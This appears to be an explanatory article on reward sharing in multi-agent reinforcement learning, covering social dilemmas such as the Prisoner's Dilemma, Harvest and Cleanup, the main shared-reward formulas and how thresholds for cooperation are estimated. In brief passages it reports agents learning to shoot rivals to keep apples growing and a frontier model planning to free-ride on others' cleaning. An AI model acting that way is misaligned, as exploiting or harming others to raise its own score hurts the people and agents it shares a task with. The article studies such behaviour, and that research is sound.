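# Reward sharing in mixed-motive dilemmas and the representative-agent assumption

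## What mixed-motive dilemmas and reward sharing are

Reward sharing is a technique for training several artificial agents together. Each agent learns from a weighted combination of its own reward and the others' rewards, called its reward mixture. Researchers use it when agents that pursue only their own reward would leave the group worse off than if they cooperated. Most researchers have given every agent the same weights. This resembles an old simplification in economics, the representative agent, which is a single modelled individual whose choices stand for those of a whole population.

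### Games with mixed motives

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The economist Thomas Schelling sorted games by how far the players' interests coincide. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives the card game Hanabi as an example of wholly common interest and the board game Go as an example of pure conflict. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how football can become mixed-motive. Teammates all want to win, but if the club pays each player a bonus for every goal they score, a striker may shoot when a pass would have served the team better.

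Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a social dilemma as a mixed-motive game that meets three conditions. First, a player can gain by defecting, which means acting for themselves. Second, cooperating, which means acting for the group, always raises the group's total payoff. Third, every player prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a player who cooperates gives 3 points to the other player, and a player who defects takes 1 point for itself and gives nothing. The table shows the row player's points first.

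| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by one point whatever the column player does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. The column player faces the same payoffs, so if both players reason correctly, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. Neither can fix this alone, because a player who switches to cooperating loses a point and only the other player benefits.

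Defection is not always dominant in a social dilemma. In Stag Hunt, defecting is better only if the other player also defects, and in Chicken, only if the other player cooperates. Willis and colleagues classify both games as partial social dilemmas and the Prisoner's Dilemma as a strict one. Social psychologists have often used a narrower definition that requires a dominant selfish choice, but Van Lange (2013) notes that this definition leaves out some situations in which self-interest conflicts with the collective interest.

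### Agents that learn from reward

A four-cell payoff table leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard in practice. Du and colleagues point out that real dilemmas unfold over time, that people can cooperate to varying degrees, and that nobody sees the entire situation. An agent must also learn how to carry out a cooperative plan, which is much harder than choosing a row in the table.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to study agents that have to learn such things. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is its current rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each available action for each observation. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward *t* steps away is weighted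 by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13 per cent of an immediate one.

The standard model for several agents is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. In most work on mixed motives, each agent sees only part of the state. Learning is also less stable than for a single agent, because whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others, and what they learned earlier may no longer hold.

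Researchers usually score a group by its collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode (one complete play of the game). This sum does not depend on how the agents divide it, so a group in which one agent takes everything can score as well as a group whose agents all receive the same reward.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Two Markov games have become the usual test environments. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) described both in the form that much later work has followed. Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Agents can also fine one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

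In Harvest, an apple can regrow on an empty square only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 0.005 with one neighbouring apple, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. Regrowth therefore takes about 20 steps on average in a thick patch and about 200 on a square with a single neighbour, in an episode of only 1,000 steps. Once agents have stripped an area, it stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, especially when others nearby would take whatever it left, but the group does best if everyone leaves enough apples for more to grow.

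McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, in which the temptation is easier to pinpoint. Apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. Eating that apple gains the agent 1 point immediately, while sparing it benefits the agent only later, and only if everyone else spares it too.

Cleanup differs from Harvest in that the agents have to do work instead of holding back. Apples grow in an orchard, while waste steadily builds up in a river some distance away. The apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and past a threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that threshold, so no agent can collect apples until at least one has cleaned. The cleaning action has a short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to use it, and it earns no reward for cleaning. An agent that stays in the orchard while others clean collects more apples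 than they do, but if every agent stays there, none of them gets any.

Neither game has an action labelled "cooperate", so Hughes and colleagues had to check by experiment that the games are dilemmas. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents defect by removing their ability to clean, and encouraged the others to clean with a small group reward, which is itself a form of reward sharing. They then compared what a cooperator and a defector earn as the number of other cooperators changes, and both games met their definition of a dilemma. That definition is looser than the one Willis and colleagues use, because it includes games in which the total reward is highest when some players defect. Cleanup is one of these games, since a group whose members all cleaned all the time would eat no apples.

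Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed to find good group outcomes in either game. Researchers still use both games to test new methods, as in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Cleanup is also part of Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent environments (*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, 2026). The problem persists with more capable agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models in two open-ended dilemmas, one built on Cleanup, and no model fully resolved either one. One agent said it could concentrate on harvesting and rely on the others to clean.

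However, agents can score well in these games without restraint. In a version of Harvest where the beam temporarily removes a rival from play, agents eventually learn to shoot one another, and the apples recover because fewer agents are left to eat them. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes this pattern from earlier work and attributes the sustainable harvest to the exclusion of rivals.

### Given and effective payoffs

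People cooperate in situations like these more often than the payoffs alone would predict. Interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology, offers an explanation that carries over directly to reward sharing. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley first formulated the theory in 1959, and the chapter *Interdependence theory* credits their 1978 book with a more comprehensive statement. They distinguished the given matrix, which holds the payoffs that the situation itself produces for each person, from the effective matrix, which people act on. The effective matrix shows how each person values those outcomes after taking the other into account.

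Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, uses a couple whose apartment needs cleaning to illustrate the step from given payoffs to the preferences people act on. The man would be happiest if his partner cleaned alone (+8) and unhappiest if he did it alone (−6). She would most like them both to clean (+5) and would most dislike it if neither did (−5). These are the given payoffs. He then reflects that it is only fair to do some of the work, and she suggests that he take the less disagreeable jobs. Their preferences are now closer together, and they act on these revised preferences. Kelley called this step a transformation of motivation.

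The transformation can favor either cooperation or defection. McKee and colleagues describe an altruistic player, who values an outcome at the other person's payoff, and a competitive player, who values it at their own payoff minus the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an altruistic row player values cooperation at 3 if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects, and values defection at 0 and 1, so cooperation becomes dominant. A competitive row player values cooperation at 0 and −4 and defection at 4 and 0, and so has a stronger reason to defect than in the original game.

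### What sharing does to the Prisoner's Dilemma

With reward sharing, the designer of the agents carries out the transformation. Each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward, the retained share, and the rest goes to the other agents in equal parts. At *s* = 1 nothing has changed. At *s* = 1/2 in a two-player game, each player receives half of its own points and half of the other's. Take the case in which the row player cooperates and the column player defects. The game pays them 0 and 4, and after sharing each has half of 0 plus half of 4, which is 2. The full table becomes:

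| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects, so it is the dominant choice and the dilemma is gone. Switching from defecting to cooperating still lowers a player's own reward by 1 point before sharing, but the player bears only half of that loss and receives half of the 3 points that the switch brings the other player, for a net gain of 1. Sharing has not changed the total reward in any cell (6, 4, 4 and 2).

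Both players have the same payoff in every cell because, with two agents, *s* = 1/2 gives the team reward, in which everyone maximises the same average.

The second table can describe either a binding contract or a change to the training signal. Willis and colleagues mean a contract, under which players actually transfer points, so a defector who meets a cooperator ends up with 2. A designer who controls the training can instead leave the game's payoffs alone and alter only the signal from which the agents learn. The defector then still collects 4 but learns as though it had received 2. Independent parties with their own interests would need something like the contract, since nothing obliges them to adopt a generous disposition.

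The same reasoning applies to a commons such as Harvest. Willis and colleagues imagine villagers who cut trees in an unowned forest and agree to give each other part of the wood. Each villager then gains less from cutting too many trees, because part of the extra wood goes to the neighbours. Each also gains more from a healthy forest, because they will receive part of what the neighbours cut in later years.

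### The same weights for everyone

So far both players have kept the same share. McKee and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers had typically set one reward mixture for the whole group, here called a common weight. They argued that this practice implies a population of agents with much the same policies, and so resembles the use of a representative agent in economics. They found this odd because a main reason to model a population agent by agent is to represent differences between individuals, and because researchers working on games of pure conflict or pure common interest had already begun to train their agents with varied opponents and partners.

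The comparison is suggestive but limited, because agents with identical preferences can still behave differently. When Hughes and colleagues gave all five agents in Cleanup the same built-in penalty for earning more than the others, the groups settled into having two agents do most of the cleaning. A common weight fixes how much each agent cares about the others' rewards, but the agents may still take on different roles.

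Giving both players the same sharing weight seems the natural choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they could swap places without changing the payoff table. Few groups are this symmetric. Du and colleagues point out that agents in realistic settings usually differ in what they can do, what they can observe and what earns them reward. It is an open question whether one weight can suit them all, and what the group loses if it does not. Separate weights might do better, but someone has to choose them, and a fair test has to distinguish the effect of giving agents different weights from the effect of sharing more overall. Even with a common weight, a designer needs to know how much sharing a given dilemma requires and whether agents can learn from a reward that depends largely on what others did.

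## Writing the shared reward

Some formulas for the shared reward are weighted sums of the agents' rewards and differ mainly in notation, so a designer can convert a weight in one into a weight in another. Others depend on how the agents' rewards compare and can lead to different behaviour in the same game.

### Weighted sums

The retained share *s* from the Prisoner's Dilemma example extends to any number of agents. If rᵢ is agent *i*'s own reward and the group has *n* agents, agent *i* learns from

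s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Willis and colleagues call this reward exchange. Suppose five agents play Harvest with *s* = 0.6 and one of them collects an apple. That agent receives 0.6 and each of the others receives 0.1. At *s* = 1/5 all five receive 0.2, which is the team reward. At *s* = 0 the agent that collected the apple gets nothing for it.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead leave each player's own payoff whole and add a multiple α of the group total:

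rᵢ + α × (sum of all agents' rewards)

The total includes the agent's own reward, so the weight on its own reward is 1 + α and the weight on each other agent's is α. As α grows, the ratio of the two weights approaches 1, and the agent behaves more and more as if it had the team reward. Apt and Schäfer define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice.

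OpenAI used a blend to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each agent's reward is

(1 − τ)·rᵢ + τ × (mean of all five team members' rewards)

The researchers named τ "team spirit". At τ = 0 each agent learns only from its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five learn from the team reward. Only team-mates shared rewards this way. The researchers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's, so an opponent's gain counted as a loss.

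Whether a formula uses a mean or a sum affects how much an agent values the others' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's, which for two players is the same as reward exchange. They noted that with more players, the agent's reward can be combined with either the average or the sum of everyone's, but that in a large group the sum would lead the agent to ignore its own reward. They used the average. The choice makes a large difference even with five agents. If the agent's own reward and the group's each get a weight of 1/2, and the group's reward is the mean of all five, each other agent counts for one-sixth as much as the agent itself. With the mean of the other four, each counts for a quarter as much, and with the sum of all five, half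 as much. Agents trained with a reported weight of 0.5 in two different papers may therefore have quite different preferences.

### Converting one weight into another

The choices of an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards depend on *k*, the ratio of the weight on another agent's reward to the weight on its own. An agent with *k* = 1/3 will give up 1 point if another agent gains more than 3 as a result. A selfish agent has *k* = 0, and an agent with the team reward has *k* = 1.

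| Formula | Weight on own reward | Weight on each other agent's | Ratio *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | s | (1 − s)/(n − 1) | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) |
| Own reward plus α × total | 1 + α | α | α/(1 + α) |
| Blend | 1 − τ + τ/n | τ/n | τ/(n − (n − 1)τ) |

Two formulas express the same preference when their ratios are equal. Equating the ratios for reward exchange and the blend gives

s = 1 − τ(n − 1)/n

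and equating those for reward exchange and the group total gives s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα). The remaining conversion, τ = nα/(1 + nα), is one of several that Apt and Schäfer prove between models of altruism.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, *s* = 3/4, α = 1/2 and τ = 1/2 all give *k* = 1/3. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. At this ratio, the other player's gain exactly offsets the loss, so the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

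In a group of five, the same ratio still corresponds to α = 1/2, but *s* falls to 3/7 (about 0.43) and τ rises to 5/7 (about 0.71). A retained share is therefore hard to interpret without the group size. When *s* = 3/4, another agent counts for a third as much as oneself in a group of two, but only a twelfth as much in a group of five.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by choosing their test values as ratios, from 20:1 in the agent's own favour down to 1:1. They did this because an agent in these games typically chooses between taking a benefit itself and leaving it to one other agent. A ratio of 20:1 corresponds to a retained share of about 0.77 in their seven-agent games and about 0.83 in their five-agent game.

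The formulas also differ in which preferences they can represent. Reward exchange allows *s* below 1/*n*, where an agent values another's reward above its own. The blend cannot represent this preference with τ between 0 and 1, and neither can the group-total formula with a positive α.

### The scale of the reward

Formulas that weight a player's own reward and the other players' rewards in the same ratio can still produce rewards of different sizes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *s* = 3/4, a player receives 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects, whatever the player does. In the group-total formula with α = 1/2, the rewards are 6 and 2. Every reward is twice as large because the weights in that formula add up to 1 + nα, which is 2 for two players and would be 3.5 for five.

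A perfectly rational player would make the same choices in both cases, but a learning agent may learn differently. In the methods that most of these studies use, the size of each policy update depends on the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. Doubling every reward doubles the advantage. Unless the training code rescales the advantage, the agent may take larger steps at the same learning rate, and any fixed bonus for trying varied actions has less influence. Dividing the group-total formula by 1 + nα removes the difference, so a comparison between formulas should include this step.

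Scale can also change the relative weight of different kinds of event. In OpenAI Five without reward sharing, an agent lost 1 point when its character died, and every agent lost 2 when the team lost its courier, a unit that carries items. At τ = 1, the team split the penalty for a death five ways, so each agent lost 0.2, but each still lost the full 2 points for the courier. Raising τ therefore made individual events less important relative to team events, in addition to making each agent's reward depend more on its teammates' rewards.

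### Inequity aversion

The weighted sums above have fixed weights. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioural economics in which an agent dislikes unequal rewards:

rᵢ − a/(n − 1) × (total by which other agents are ahead of *i*) − b/(n − 1) × (total by which *i* is ahead of other agents)

Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. (They write α and β for *a* and *b*, but their α is unrelated to Apt and Schäfer's.) The economists who proposed the model argued that *a* is larger than *b* for most people, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Their own agents did best with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05.

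The formula becomes a weighted sum once the agent's rank is known. For an agent ahead of everyone else, it simplifies to (1 − *b*)·rᵢ plus *b* times the others' mean, which is reward exchange with *s* = 1 − *b*. At *b* = 0.05, such an agent keeps 95 per cent of its own reward. For an agent behind everyone else, it becomes (1 + *a*)·rᵢ minus *a* times the others' mean. The weight on the others' rewards is negative, so the agent benefits when those rewards fall.

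This gives an agent that has fallen behind a reason to punish. Suppose two agents have 0 and 10 points, and the poorer one loses 1 point to fine the other 50. Before the fine, the poorer agent's utility is 0 − 5 × 10 = −50. Afterwards the agents have −1 and −40 points, and its utility is −1 − 0.05 × 39, or about −3. Reward exchange gives an agent a reason not to punish. In a group of five with *s* = 0.6, the same fine lowers the punisher's reward by 0.6 for its own lost point and by another 5 for its share of the target's loss.

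In Cleanup, where someone has to do the cleaning, guilt increased cooperation and envy did not. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt directly makes defection less attractive, if enough agents have it, while a single envious agent can deter others from defecting by fining them.

Agents in a Markov game rarely collect rewards at the same moment, so the formula needs an adjustment. Without one, an agent would incur the guilt penalty whenever it ate an apple and the envy penalty whenever another agent did. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals. At each step, they multiply each agent's total by a constant below 1 and add the agent's new reward. If the constant were 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps earlier would still count for about 35% of its original reward. Each agent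 can observe everyone's running total.

Inequity aversion also applies the penalty sooner. When an agent strips a patch in Harvest, the group's loss comes later, and a weighted sum includes it only then, so the agent has to connect the loss with an action many steps earlier. Guilt reduces the agent's reward as soon as it earns more than the others. Hughes and colleagues argue that this early signal makes the long-term harm of defecting easier to learn.

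### Social Value Orientation

In social psychology, a person's Social Value Orientation (SVO) is their preferred division of reward between themselves and others. Psychologists express it as an angle. Each outcome is a point on a graph, with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' mean reward on the vertical axis. The point's angle from the horizontal axis describes the division. It is 0° when only the agent gains, 45° when the division is equal, and 90° when only the others gain.

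McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle and penalised it for missing the target:

rᵢ − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is the arctangent of the others' mean reward divided by the agent's own, and *w* sets the strength of the preference. They used running totals here too, as Hughes and colleagues had. They set *w* to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values that gave uniform groups of 90° agents their highest collective return. Even with these small weights, the penalty can add up because it can recur at every step. With angles in radians, an agent in HarvestPatch could lose up to 0.31 points per step, or about 300 over a 1,000-step episode, compared with the 1 point it gets for an apple.

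The SVO formula is not a weighted sum, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the others' mean reward to the agent's own. Three points each and 30 points each both lie at 45°, so an agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty in either case. Suppose this agent has 3 points and the others' mean rises from 3 to 10. Under reward exchange with *s* = 1/2, the agent's reward would rise from 3 to 6.5. Under the SVO formula, the observed angle moves to about 73°, and at *w* = 0.2 the agent's utility falls from 3 to about 2.9.

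An agent with a 90° target incurs no penalty if it has nothing and the others have something, whether their mean reward is 1 or 100. It prefers that the reward go to others, but not that they get as much as possible. The first term of the formula still counts the agent's own reward in full, so the two parts of its utility conflict.

The table gives the row player's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma under each formula, with weights large enough to affect whether that player cooperates.

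| | Both cooperate | Only row cooperates | Only row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Reward exchange, *s* = 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion, *a* = *b* = 1/2 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| SVO penalty, 45°, *w* = 2 | 3 | −1.57 | 2.43 | 1 |
| SVO penalty, 90°, *w* = 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.57 |

Reward exchange makes cooperation dominant, as before. With inequity aversion or a 45° target, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates too. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, and neither formula penalises equal rewards. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which the players can still get stuck at this worse outcome. A 90° target makes cooperation dominant again.

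Later papers use the same name for a different formula. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) distinguishes McKee and colleagues' penalty from a "vector-projection" version:

rᵢ·cos θ + (others' mean reward)·sin θ

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also uses this version, without running totals. The reward is a weighted sum, equivalent apart from scale to reward exchange with *s* = cos θ/(cos θ + sin θ). An angle of about 18° gives *s* = 3/4, and 45° gives *s* = 1/2 for any group size, which equals the team reward only when there are two agents. At 90° the agent ignores its own reward, whereas in the penalty version it still receives that reward in full. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* describes another variant, which adds the projection to the agent's own reward, so even an agent at 45° favours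 itself. Results for agents at 45° are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same formula.

### Transfers and built-in preferences

A designer can use any of these formulas as a training signal, but agents that want to share rewards by contract have fewer options, because every point one agent receives has to come from another. Reward exchange meets this condition, since the fractions of each agent's reward add up to 1. The blend also meets it, because it works like a common fund: everyone puts in a fraction τ of their reward and receives an equal share of the total. The group-total formula doesn't meet it. At α = 1/2, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would give the agents 12 points when the game produces only 6, so someone outside the game would have to supply the rest. Dividing by 1 + nα solves this problem as well. Inequity aversion and the SVO penalty fail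 the condition for the opposite reason, since they take away points that nobody receives.

A contract also needs a currency that all the players value equally and a way to bind them to it. To bind the players, Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, smart contracts (code that runs when certain conditions are met), or programs that play on the players' behalf and can inspect one another beforehand. Even then, a player may have no reason to sign. In Chicken, a player who is confident that the other will cooperate expects 4 points from defecting but would get only 3 under an agreement that secures mutual cooperation.

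Transfers and built-in preferences also differ in whose incentives they change. A transfer gives the recipient a reason to help the giver. Suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to handing over 40 per cent of its points and the column player promises nothing. Row still does best by defecting. Column then gets 1.4 points if it defects (its own 1 plus 0.4 from row) and 1.6 if it cooperates (40 per cent of row's 4), so it cooperates. Row keeps 2.4 points. Without the transfer, each would have had 1.

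A built-in preference changes only the agent that has it. If the row player weighs both rewards equally and the column player is selfish, row cooperates, column defects, and their rewards are 0 and 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent in a social dilemma can be exploited in this way.

They also show that such a preference can benefit the agent that has it in a Stag Hunt. In their version, hunting together gives each player 2 points and foraging gives 1, while the reward for hunting alone varies. If hunting alone gives −2, a selfish agent hunts only when it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 3/4. For an agent that weighs both rewards equally, the threshold is 3/8, because it also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone. If the partner is learning too, it can learn that hunting now earns more than foraging, and both players end up with 2 points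 instead of 1. An agent whose partner does not adapt would do better to stay selfish.

Building in a preference is therefore the simpler method when one designer trains the whole group, since no agent has to agree and the designer can read every agent's reward. A designer who controls only one agent can still build in a preference without the others' consent, but needs information about their rewards and risks having the agent exploited. Parties with separate interests are safer with a transfer, if they can enforce it.

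## Finding how much reward must be shared

Cooperation was dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player kept half of their own reward, but they could have kept more without changing that. If every player keeps the same share, the self-interest level, s*, is the largest share at which the dilemma is still resolved, meaning that every player does best by cooperating whatever the others do. Researchers can calculate s* in a few lines of algebra when a game has a small payoff table, but for a game like Harvest they have to train agents at several shares and compare the results.

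### The threshold in simple games

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who switches from defecting to cooperating bears *s* × 1 of its own loss and receives (1 − *s*) × 3 of the other player's gain, so cooperating pays when

s × 1 < (1 − s) × 3

or *s* < 3/4. The comparison comes out the same whether the other player cooperates or defects, so s* = 3/4. Each player needs to share only a quarter of its points.

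The same reasoning works for any number of players. Call what a player gains by defecting the temptation, and the total that the others lose as a result the harm. Each of the others passes on (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) of its reward to the defector, who therefore bears that fraction of the harm. Cooperating pays when *s* × temptation is smaller than this fraction of the harm, which rearranges to

s < harm / (harm + (n − 1) × temptation)

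In some games the temptation to defect depends on what the other players do, and s* is then the lowest threshold across those cases. In the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt that Willis and colleagues use, when defecting is tempting, it gains a player 1 point and lowers the other player's score by 2, so both games have s* = 2/3.

The formula also shows why the team reward is always enough in a social dilemma. Cooperating raises the group's total, so the harm from defecting is larger than the temptation. If the two were equal, the threshold would be 1/*n*, and any extra harm raises it.

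Making cooperation dominant is a stricter standard than Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which requires only that some outcome with the highest total reward be a Nash equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation between selfish players is already such an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero and no sharing is necessary. But a selfish player who doubts its partner will still defect. Sharing a third of the reward removes the reason to defect, whatever the player believes about its partner.

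Playing the game many times does not change s* if the players know when it will end. Their choices in the last round cannot affect later rounds, so they play it as they would a single round. Since play in the last round is then already settled, the same reasoning applies to the second-last round, and to each round before it.

### Public goods and larger groups

In a public goods game, each of *n* players has $1 and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by *m*, and the players split it equally. With five players and a multiplier of 3, each contributed dollar returns 60 cents to every player, including the contributor. The contributor is 40 cents worse off, and the other four gain $2.40 in total. The threshold is therefore 2.40/(2.40 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.6, and in general it is *m*/*n*.

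Willis and colleagues add a complication that matters for learned games. Suppose contributions earn a multiplier of 3 up to some cap and only 2 beyond it. With five players, everyone contributes exactly up to the cap if they each retain a share between 0.4 and 0.6, and they contribute everything only if they retain less than 0.4. A group can therefore cooperate a good deal even when its members keep too much of their rewards for full cooperation.

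The Prisoner's Dilemma also extends to larger groups. Let a defector take *d* points for itself, and let a cooperator hand out *c* points in equal parts to all the others. The temptation is *d* and the harm is *c*, so

s* = c / (c + d(n − 1))

With *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, the threshold falls quickly as the group grows.

| Players | s* | Share under the team reward (1/*n*) | Weight on each other player relative to own, at s* |
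|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1/3 |

Willis and colleagues attribute the fall to how the benefit of cooperating is spread across the group. In a group of ten, each of the others receives only a third of a point from a cooperator, so each has little to give back. A cooperator can recover the points it gives up only if everyone passes on a large part of their reward.

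The last column shows that the ratio *k* stays at 1/3. Players in larger groups keep a smaller share only because they extend the same concern to more players, so a low s* in a large group is weak evidence that the dilemma is unusually hard.

When players affect each other unevenly, they can sometimes keep more of their own reward by directing their transfers to particular players. The general self-interest level, g*, measures how much they can keep.

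### Estimating the threshold in learned games

Harvest has no payoff table from which to read the temptation and the harm. The agents can also cooperate to any degree, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour alone whether they are cooperating fully. Willis and colleagues therefore count agents with a retained share *s* as fully cooperative if they achieve as high a collective return as agents with the team reward.

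The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time until the group is complete, with each agent learning only from its own reward.
2. Introduce reward exchange and lower *s* in stages, continuing to train the same agents at each stage.
3. Average the collective return at the end of each stage over several independent runs, and find the value of *s* with the highest average.
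4. Test which of the other values did significantly worse than the best one. The estimate of s* is the largest value that did not.

The test is deliberately hard because it starts with selfish agents. A group that starts out cooperative might keep cooperating at a retained share that would not lead selfish agents to start. If selfish agents start to cooperate once sharing reaches a certain level, cooperation is probably the only outcome learning can settle on at that level. Agents that had trained only alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others to unlearn, also learned to cooperate at shares slightly above the estimated threshold.

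The researchers applied the procedure to three games from Melting Pot. Seven agents played Commons Harvest, where apples grow in patches as in HarvestPatch, and seven played Clean Up, the Melting Pot version of Cleanup. Five played Externality Mushrooms, described below. Each agent had its own neural network, so agents could take on different roles. Each stage lasted 18 million steps, and the researchers ran the whole sequence five times, each with a different random seed.

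In Commons Harvest, the commons problem emerged as selfish agents were added one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches early and then had nothing left to eat. In a larger group, more agents share the future loss from each apple eaten, so each agent has less reason to leave apples unpicked.

Sharing reversed the collapse. The table gives the average collective return near the threshold, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

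| Retained share | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

In Commons Harvest, the return nearly doubled between 0.33 and 0.29 and then levelled off. The wide spread at 0.33 suggests that only some groups had recovered at that level. Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, the return rose more gradually, and they put s* between 0.25 and 0.29.

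A recording of Clean Up illustrates the change in behavior. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned by picking.

These thresholds are lower than the 0.75 of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma mostly because the groups are larger. With seven agents, a share of 0.33 means that each other agent counts for a third as much as oneself, and a share of 0.29 means 40 per cent as much. In Clean Up the figure is between 40 and 50 per cent. The agents therefore need to weight one another's rewards only slightly more than the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do.

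The estimates are rough, and their ranges reflect the gaps between the values the researchers tried, not statistical uncertainty. The estimate for Clean Up also depends on the significance level. The researchers counted a value as worse if the test gave a p-value below 0.1, and the p-value for 0.29 was 0.06. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the same data would have put s* between 0.29 and 0.33, as in Commons Harvest. A test on only five runs can also miss real differences, which tends to make the estimate of s* too high.

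The standard of full cooperation also depends on the learning method. Even the best groups of seven in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples than one agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that agents with the team reward would have earned more if one had harvested while the other six sat in an empty corner. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners. The procedure therefore finds the largest share at which a particular learning method does about as well as it can, and a better method might have a different threshold.

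### A simpler rule for more games

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler version of this analysis on nine games from *SocialJax*, their collection of fast dilemma games for training agents. They set the sharing ratio *k* directly, from 0 (selfish agents) to 1 (the team reward) in steps of 0.25. For each game, they chose the smallest ratio whose return reached 95 per cent of the best return. The table shows six of the games, with the chosen ratio in bold.

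| Game | *k* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | **727** | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | **162** | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | **1,780** | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | **415** | 410 | 398 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** |

Every game needed some sharing, but the amount varied widely. In Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or earn more by mining gold together, a quarter of the weight was enough. In Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable once its owner gives it away, any move away from the team reward hurt performance. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to take gifts without returning them is especially strong in this game.

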